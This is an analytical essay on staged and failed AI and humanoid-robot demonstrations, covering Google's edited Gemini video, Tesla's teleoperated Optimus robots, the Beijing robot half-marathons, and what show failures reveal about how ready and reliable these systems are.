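On 6 December 2023, Google introduced Gemini, an AI model that handles both pictures and text, with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". In the video, a person draws, gestures and moves objects on a table while apparently talking with the model, which answers at once. In one scene, the person silently makes the signs for rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini names the game.

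Google published *How it's Made* the same day. In it, Chen (2023), a creative director at the company, shows the still pictures and written prompts behind scenes like these. When given only the picture of a fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised the game when given all three pictures together and a hint that this was a game. For a trick with a ball under shuffled cups, the prompt explained the positions and included two worked examples. Chen wrote that Gemini would not always get this right, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes seemed to confuse it.

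Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real" and said the company had only shortened parts of it (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead the Gemini project, also said the prompts and answers were real. According to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023), he described the video as an illustration of what developers could build, made to inspire them.

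The answers do seem to have come from Gemini, but shortening a question, unlike shortening an answer, can hide help given to the model. In the video, the person asks whether drawings of the sun, Saturn and Earth are in the correct order. The written prompt also told Gemini to consider their distance from the sun. Cutting that hint makes the model look more capable than it was. Vinyals later showed Gemini answering without it, but TechCrunch points out that he had first told the model that it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of objects. The word "shortened" also doesn't cover the change from typed questions about still pictures to a spoken conversation about live video.

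Google stated at the start of the video that it had shortened sequences throughout. *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, notes that the admission about reduced delays and the link to Chen's explanation were in the video's description, where viewers had to click "more" to see them. TechCrunch called the video fake but thought nobody would have objected if Google had described it at the start as a stylised representation. That seems right, because viewers would then have known not to expect a live conversation.

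The National Advertising Division, which monitors American advertising for the industry, later opened an inquiry. In September 2024, Google agreed to remove the video from search results and show it only alongside the explanation, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024). The division closed the case without deciding whether the video was misleading.

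### Optimus among the guests

On 10 October 2024, Tesla showed its planned robotaxi to invited guests at a film studio in Burbank, California. Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with the guests. The robots walked by themselves, but employees elsewhere oversaw many of the conversations and games, according to unnamed people cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). One of these people said Elon Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, which left too little time to prepare the software. Musk did not mention the operators in his webcast remarks.

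Tesla only partly hid the robots' operators. When a guest asked the robot at the bar whether somebody was controlling it, the voice replied that it was "assisted by a human". An employee with a signalling device stood near each robot, according to Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’*.

Guests and analysts reacted very differently. Gene Munster, an investor, said he had been "fooled", though he still thought the event gave a glimpse of the product's potential. Xataka On's *We thought we were seeing the future at Tesla's presentation* reports that Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley believed people had helped the robots and saw no "significant progress". According to TechSpot, many attendees did not feel misled and took the evening as a preview. Munster's remark is unusually direct evidence that learning about the operators changed someone's conclusion. Musk could have prevented Munster's mistake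 with one sentence on the webcast, which would have done little to spoil the evening for those enjoying it as a preview.

### New ways to fail

A hidden operator prevents many of the errors that an AI model would make, such as misunderstanding a mumbled question. But the robot then depends on a person, a network and the software between them. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. Cameras on the robot send video to a headset that the operator wears.
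2. Sensors record how the operator moves.
3. Software converts those movements into target positions for the robot's joints.
4. The robot's own controller moves the joints while trying to keep its balance.

A remote operator may misjudge a distance or make a gesture that was not meant for the robot. If the connection drops, the robot has to stop safely by itself. It also has to balance itself, even when a person controls its arms, because it may tip too far to recover before the operator can react. A sudden reach by the operator can make balancing harder.

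A rehearsed sequence avoids untried combinations of steps, but the presenter can depart from it, for instance by opening the iPhone's browser before sending the email. An edited video cannot break down in front of an audience, but it can still contain a wrong answer that nobody caught, as Google's Bard advertisement did.

Presenters risk exposure with every method they hide, and suspicion alone can do damage. When Meta's assistant gave the same wrong answer twice, some people wondered whether it was repeating replies from a rehearsal.

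### The fall in Miami

In December 2025, an Optimus robot handed out bottles of water at Tesla's "Autonomy Visualized" event in its Miami store. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a video posted to Reddit in which the robot knocks some of the bottles off the table, moves both hands up towards its head and falls over backwards.

Many viewers inferred that the robot was copying a hidden operator who had just pulled off a headset. Jalopnik's *Tesla Robot Teleoperator Crashes Out In Hilarious Fashion* presents the operator as fact. But the video shows no operator, and BGR's *Tesla Optimus Robot's Public Failure Has To Be Seen To Be Believed* describes the same gesture as "mock disbelief".

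The inference is reasonable, because the gesture fits an operator removing a headset and Tesla had used operators the year before. However, Tesla has also trained its robots on recordings of workers wearing headsets and motion-capture suits, and a program might have learned the gesture from a worker taking a headset off at the end of a session. That is a guess, and a live operator still seems more likely. Tesla had not commented when Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote.

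Even if there was an operator, taking off the headset may not have caused the fall. According to Newsio's *Tesla Optimus robot takes a suspicious tumble in new demo* (2025), the robot was already losing its balance when its hands went up. The operator could have seen the bottles fall, realised the robot was toppling and given up.

Electrek (2025) argues that the fall did little harm, since robots often fall during development and Boston Dynamics never lost credibility by releasing films of its own failures. The gesture was the embarrassing part because it undermined the claim that the robot worked without a person controlling it. Two months earlier, Musk had said that nobody was controlling an Optimus that performed kung fu at a film premiere. He may have been right, but the use of undisclosed operators in 2024 gave people a reason to doubt him.

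### Arguments for and against staging

There are good reasons to stage a demonstration. An operator can notice a child reaching for a robot in a situation new to its software. Cutting long waits makes a video easier to follow. Developers and investors also need to see what a company plans to build, and sometimes the only way to show them is to act it out, as SunSoft did when its platform lacked a function.

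None of these reasons requires secrecy. A sign reading "a person is controlling the arms and voice" would leave the robot just as safe and the plan just as clear. Companies have a commercial reason to omit the sign, because audiences are likely to be less impressed by a robot if they know a person is controlling it.

The main argument against undisclosed staging is that it leads people to misjudge how ready a product is. After the Burbank event, the analyst Dan Ives wrote that Optimus was "potentially much closer to a reality" than people had thought. Two years later, Musk was aiming to deliver it to customers in late 2027 and citing problems with its hands, durability and AI (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026). When Tesla showed an Optimus in London in December 2026, it had no British price, order page or delivery date (Modern Robotics,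 *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station*, 2026). Musk's bold forecasts were also a reason for optimism in 2024.

A buyer who makes the same mistake may end up with a robot that needs constant help. A regulator's mistake could be worse, because watching a teleoperated robot step carefully around children shows that the operator is careful, but not what the robot would do alone.

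Undisclosed staging also makes honest demonstrations harder to recognise. In July 2026, Musk said that all the popular humanoid demonstrations online were scripted or remotely controlled, according to 凤凰网. He was promoting Optimus at the time and the claim is too sweeping, but viewers often cannot tell whether a demonstration was staged. Unitree's promotional video for its H2-X shows the robot fighting off an intruder and lifting a car off a trapped person. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that the video never shows whether an operator was steering the robot.

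### Whether a visible failure is a sign of honesty

An embarrassing failure is good evidence that a run was live, because a company would normally cut it from a recording. Gemini froze twice at Google's phone launch in 2024, which made the presenter's assurance that the demonstrations were live easier to believe. Some failures are scripted, as SunSoft's was, but those usually end with the presenter fixing the problem.

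A failure is much weaker evidence about whether the system was autonomous. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a robot video shows the best of several takes, a 25% chance that it shows a single live run with a hidden operator, and a 25% chance that it shows a single live run by an autonomous robot. Suppose also that the best take would never include a fall, and that robots fall in 10% of live runs with or without an operator. If the robot falls, the viewer can rule out a chosen take, but a hidden operator and an autonomous robot are still equally likely, at 50% each.

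If autonomous robots instead fall in 20% of live runs, the chance that this one was autonomous rises to two-thirds. That is only because autonomous robots are less reliable in this example, so the fall is also evidence that the robot isn't ready for customers.

Spectators can learn more by choosing the task themselves and asking who is controlling the robot. If its makers say all its software runs on board, spectators can also ask to see it work with its radio links off, provided the emergency stop does not need those links.

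## Whether show failures reveal a systematic gap in testing

When a robot falls over on stage, some people conclude that its makers tested it under the wrong conditions, and that shows keep exposing the same mistake. Others think that AI systems fail now and then wherever they run, and that the public mostly hears about the failures that happen in front of a camera. The first view depends on four premises:

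1. Show conditions differ from tested conditions.
2. The differences make failure more likely.
3. The differences caused the known incidents.
4. Failures at shows predict trouble in ordinary use.

### Differences that affect the system

No two runs happen under identical conditions, so a difference between a test and a show matters only if it affects whether the system works. It clearly did at Meta's Connect event, where the audience wore glasses that responded to the presenter's voice, and at Apple's 2010 event, where the audience brought hundreds of pocket routers. But Google's Bard could have given its wrong answer about the Webb telescope in any test, because appearing in an advertisement didn't change how the model ran.

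Teams can also remove a difference between testing and the show by preparing for the venue itself. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing in 2025, most of the autonomous robots steered by the white lines on the track, and many drifted out of their lanes. For the second games, in August 2026, teams mapped the stadium in 3D beforehand and fitted the robots with scanners that located them on the map to within centimetres. 韩 and colleagues report that far fewer robots left their lanes.

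### The missing denominator

To find out whether shows make failure more likely, a researcher needs to compare the failure rate with an audience to the rate without one. Calculating either rate requires the total number of runs, but companies rarely publish how many of their demonstrations went well.

The five spectators whom robots struck or knocked over in China between November 2025 and June 2026 illustrate the difficulty. Figures on the rental business allow a rough estimate of the number of shows. iiMedia estimated that customers spent 1 billion yuan on rentals in 2025, and Lei Yonglin's prices suggest that each show cost about 4,000 yuan. On those figures, robots would have given around 250,000 shows that year, or about 170,000 in eight months at the same pace. That would be roughly one reported injury for every 33,000 shows.

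That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Some of the money paid for other services, one operator's prices may not be typical, and the business was growing fast. Reporters also may not have heard about minor bruises. Even with an accurate figure, showing that performances are more dangerous than other uses would require a similar count for laboratories and workplaces.

### Cameras and popular clips

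At a show, many people are already filming when something goes wrong, while a factory may have only one security camera running, and the company decides who sees the recording. The table shows how much this could distort people's impression of where robots fail most often. Its numbers are all invented and assume that the robots fail equally often in both places.

| | Shows | Workplaces |
|---|---|---|
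| Runs | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 2% |
| Failures | 20 | 1,000 |
| Share of failures that reach the public as video | 95% | 1% |
| Public videos of failures | 19 | 10 |
| Public videos per 1,000 runs | 19 | 0.2 |

There would be almost twice as many videos of failures from shows as from workplaces, although workplaces had 50 times as many failures. Judged by videos per run, shows would look 95 times worse. They would still look 19 times worse even if robots failed five times as often in workplaces as at shows.

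People also prefer to share clips that are funny or alarming. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video from practice for the August games in which a robot sprints past the finish line, hits a padded wall, staggers backwards and lands on its head in a shower of sparks. The clip had gone viral before the games opened. According to Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026), the games included 1,301 matches with 2,056 robots, so one crash is a poor guide to how the robots generally performed.

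A popular clip can also mislead people about who failed. After Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025, a video of a collapsing Unitree G1 spread widely. TechNode's *Beijing hosts world’s first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025) reports that Unitree said it had not entered the race, so another team was presumably using its robot.

Even with complete counts, a researcher would need many runs to detect a difference in failure rates. If a robot fails in 5% of runs without an audience and 10% of runs with one, it would take about 430 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Beijing district that now makes companies register every robot show could eventually supply the figures for shows, but its scheme started with seven robots.

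### How two databases collect incidents

Two public collections gather reports of AI incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news articles and groups those about the same event. An AI model writes a summary and explains whether each article describes actual harm, possible harm or neither. Anyone can submit a published report to the other collection, the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one.

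In December 2025, a Unitree G1 robot kicked an engineer in China while copying his movements during a test. For the OECD monitor's entry on the kick, *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), automatic collection gathered 21 articles from four days. The AI model labelled 16 of them as reports of an incident, one as a hazard (something that could have caused harm), and four as background, including a forecast of technology trends for 2026.

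The article labelled as a hazard has nearly the same headline as two articles labelled as incidents. The model also gives different causes for different articles, such as an error in measuring distance for one and a delay in copying the engineer's movements for another. If the delay was the cause, the robot may have been repeating the engineer's own kick a moment too late.

A single kick led to 21 articles, a count that reflects the story's popularity rather than the severity of the injury. Many of the headlines mention that Elon Musk responded with a laughing emoji.

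Neither collection can show what share of demonstrations fail, because both rely on published reports and nobody reports on a demonstration in which nothing went wrong. They also miss failures that companies keep to themselves. If entries about humanoid robots doubled in a year, the robots might have become more dangerous, or there might be twice as many of them, or more journalists writing about them.

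The collections are more useful for finding out what can go wrong. One confirmed case of a robot kicking someone proves that it can happen, and an organiser who reads a dozen entries will have a better idea of where to put the barriers.

### Two races with a known number of starters

Races are among the few public events where organisers count how many robots take part and how many succeed. Beijing held half-marathons for humanoids in April 2025 and April 2026.

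Sources differ slightly on the results of the first race. Bloomberg's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reports that four of 21 robots finished within the four-hour limit. Semafor's *Robots compete in Beijing half marathon* (2025) counts six finishers, probably including two late ones. UNB's *Humanoid robot beats human half-marathon record in Beijing race* (2026) also gives six, but out of 20 teams. In the second race, which had a shorter time limit of 3 hours 40 minutes, 47 of 102 teams finished, according to *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (Tao, Chen and Niu, 2026).

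| Race and source | Entrants | Finishers | Finish rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Bloomberg | 21 robots | 4, within the limit | 19% |
| 2025, Semafor | 21 robots | 6 | 29% |
| 2025, UNB | 20 teams | 6 | 30% |
| 2026, Tao and colleagues | 102 teams | 47 | 46% |

The number of teams in the second race is not entirely certain. Newsgd's *China's humanoid robot half marathon showcases nationwide industry momentum* (2026) puts it at over 70, which would raise the finish rate to as much as 67%.

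The robots improved much more in speed than in reliability. The winning time fell by more than two-thirds, from 2 hours 40 minutes to 50 minutes 26 seconds. The finish rate rose to 46%, from either 19% or 29% depending on which 2025 count is right. If the robots had not become more reliable, a change as large as the one from 29% to 46% would happen by chance about one time in seven, and one as large as that from 19% to 46% about one time in 40. Both calculations treat the teams as a random sample, which they were not.

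A robot could also finish despite faults during the race. The 2025 winner fell once and needed three battery changes. In 2026, one robot fell at the start line and another hit a barrier, according to WYSU (2026).

The second race also allows a rough comparison between robots with and without a human operator. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) states that 38% of the teams used fully autonomous navigation, which would be about 39 of the 102. Of the finishers, 18 were autonomous and 29 were remote-controlled, a finish rate of about 46% for both groups, so a human operator did not noticeably help robots finish. But the teams chose their own method, and the more skilled ones may have preferred autonomy.

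In both years, more than half the entrants failed, but probably not mainly because a crowd was watching. A robot has to keep its motors cool and its batteries charged for the whole distance, and the 2026 course included more than ten types of terrain, according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). After the first race, a robotics professor blamed the poor results on a "hardware robustness problem".

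Beijing government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026) describes a full-scale simulation of the second race, held with more than 70 teams on the night of 11 April, eight days before the race. If the same teams finished far more often in the simulation than on race day, that would suggest race-day conditions had hurt them. The comparison would be imperfect because the teams also had a week to repair and adjust their robots.

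### A successful gala and failures in private

Some of the most demanding shows go well. On 16 February 2026, humanoid robots performed in the Spring Festival Gala, a live televised Chinese New Year show. Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) describes Unitree's robots handling swords and nunchucks beside human martial artists, vaulting over tables, and flipping more than three metres into the air from a launcher. Even Understanding AI's sceptical *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026) calls the performance "stunning" and the dancing perfectly synchronised.

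Unitree had been preparing for the gala since November, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* (2026). The robots used lidar to find their positions on stage, and a control system coordinated them to within milliseconds. A careful team can therefore manage a crowded stage and a live broadcast, but few shows in shopping malls get three months of preparation.

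One evening without failures is also weak evidence about the robots' failure rate. If 24 robots had taken part and none had fallen, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above about 12% per robot.

Failures also happen with no audience present. The engineer in December 2025 was running a test, and so were REK's technicians when their suspended robot began to thrash. Uber's self-driving cars had 37 crashes and other incidents on public roads before the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. These cases show that robots do not fail only at shows, but they have the same weakness as evidence from shows, because most are known only from a leaked video or an official investigation.

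### Would the same fault occur in ordinary use?

The third and fourth premises are easier to judge one incident at a time, so the table shows whether each fault could also occur in ordinary use.

| Incident | Fault | Could it occur in ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4 launch, 2010 | Hundreds of Wi-Fi networks interfered with one another | Rarely, except in similar crowds |
| Meta's cooking demonstration, 2025 | The presenter's wake phrase started other people's glasses | Yes, if another person or a television says the phrase nearby |
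| Meta's cooking demonstration, 2025 | Redirected traffic overloaded a development server | Probably not, because customers use other servers |
| Meta's video call, 2025 | The display went to sleep just as the call arrived | Yes, until Meta fixed the bug |
| AIdol's fall in Moscow, 2025 | Either poor lighting or weak balance control | Probably, since homes can be dark and weak balance matters anywhere |
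| Google's Bard advertisement, 2023 | The model gave a false answer that staff did not catch | Yes, and most users would not check it either |
| Bing's long conversations, 2023 | The chatbot behaved erratically as conversations grew | Yes, and early users were already using it normally |
| Volvo demonstration, 2015 | The driver apparently relied on pedestrian detection that the car did not have | Yes, an owner could make the same mistake |
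| Kick in Xiangyang, 2025 | An operator started a high kick too close to a child | Yes at other shows, but not in a job that involves no kicking |

The answer is yes in most of these cases, but that does not mean most show failures predict trouble in ordinary use. These incidents are well known partly because they were striking, and several of the explanations come from the companies involved.

The table also shows a tension between the third and fourth premises. Meta's setup for the show overloaded the server, so the failure is weak evidence of what customers would experience. Bard's false answer is good evidence about the product, but show conditions did not cause it. An incident reveals a gap in testing only if the testers left out something that is present both at the show and in ordinary use.

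Several incidents involved conditions that testing had missed but that could also occur in ordinary use. Meta's rehearsals did not include other people's glasses close enough to hear the speaker, which could also happen in a home. Microsoft had not expected people to chat with Bing for two hours, but some of its first users did. The high kick is another example if the rental company never practised keeping children at a distance, but its training records are not public.

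For many humanoid robots, appearing at shows is ordinary use. IDC estimates that manufacturers shipped more than 18,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that over 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. A robot that kicks a child at a mall has therefore failed at the kind of work many of these machines do every day. The large share of robots working at shows also helps explain why so many of the known failures happened there.

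### Bosworth's defence

Andrew Bosworth relied partly on reviews to argue that the demonstrations at Connect had failed, not the product. UploadVR quotes him as saying that critics who had tried the glasses were "under no obligation" to write nice things about them. It adds that several news outlets, including The Verge, had tried the video calls and found they worked.

This is a good argument about how the glasses normally perform. Independent reviewers choose what to try and have little reason to hide a fault, so their experience is better evidence than a few minutes on stage. But their experience doesn't rule out a rare bug. If a bug affected 1% of calls, for example, and reviewers made 50 calls between them, there would be a 61% chance that none of them encountered it.

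The missed call exposed a bug in the glasses' own software that earlier trial calls had not, so the demonstration served as a test. Bosworth said that Meta had since fixed the bug.

Bosworth suggested that the unusual number of radios in the hall was a reason to discount a failure on stage. If so, there is a similar reason to discount a success, because customers rarely have a script, a prepared kitchen or engineers waiting nearby.

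### How a show can make a system look better than it is

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot and once directed MIT's AI laboratory, has long warned about this opposite error. His *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* distinguishes performance, which is what a system does on one task, from competence, which is its general ability across related tasks. People who see the performance immediately estimate the competence, and Brooks thinks they usually estimate it far too high. He told Scientific American, in a remark quoted by MIT News, that seeing a robot do one thing "fools us" into crediting it with a human's general competence.

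A person who can do a backflip can almost certainly climb stairs, but the same inference is unreliable for robots. *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025) reports that speakers at a Fortune conference warned against being dazzled by videos of humanoids flipping, dancing and kickboxing. During a backflip, a robot mainly has to control its own body above a flat floor, which developers can simulate accurately. On stairs, it also has to judge the height and depth of each step and place its feet correctly, and a slightly misplaced foot makes the next step harder.

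A company can completely hide a system's lack of competence by choosing which tasks to demonstrate. Suppose a robot can do 30 out of 100 household jobs and always succeeds at those 30. If the company picks three of those 30 for a demonstration, the robot will complete them all, but if the audience picks three of the 100 at random, it will complete all three less than 3% of the time.

At the gala, a robot from the company Galbot cracked walnuts, folded clothes and put sausages on skewers. Xinhua, China's state news agency, presented this as a sign that the industry was moving from showmanship towards practical use. In the RoboDojo trials, even the best control program failed most of its attempts at a set of difficult tasks. The trials used different robots and tasks, so the two results are compatible, but a viewer who saw only the gala would probably have expected a much higher score.

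Arranging the surroundings also helps robots perform. The sprinters at the August games ran without an operator's guidance, but a person had to start most of them, and they carried a map of the stadium. They would need a new map before running in an unfamiliar building. A race also leaves some abilities untested, such as handling objects (TechRepublic, *China’s Robot Half Marathon Was More Than a Stunt*, 2026).

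In his talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) also says that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each further nine of reliability, such as 99.99%. His main example is self-driving. He first rode in a car from what is now Waymo on a California freeway in 2012, and 13 years later people could still hire such cars only in parts of a few American cities.

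Brooks bases the rule on long experience, not systematic data, and newer technologies may develop faster. He also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for some jobs. The half-marathons are partly evidence against his rule, because few people would have expected the winner's speed to triple in a year. But the rule is about reliability, and most teams in 2026 still did not finish.

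Some experts see demonstrations as more informative than Brooks does. A roboticist interviewed by Scientific American used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, but now thinks they are at least six years away, after seeing robots do useful things in human spaces sooner than expected. A specialist who knows which tasks were recently impossible can learn a lot from a single success. Even so, the new estimate puts at least six years between a convincing demonstration and a robot that people can keep at home.

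According to the same roboticist, one remaining obstacle is that the fast step a humanoid takes to catch itself when falling is unsafe. Spectators never see that step when a robot keeps its balance through a short routine.
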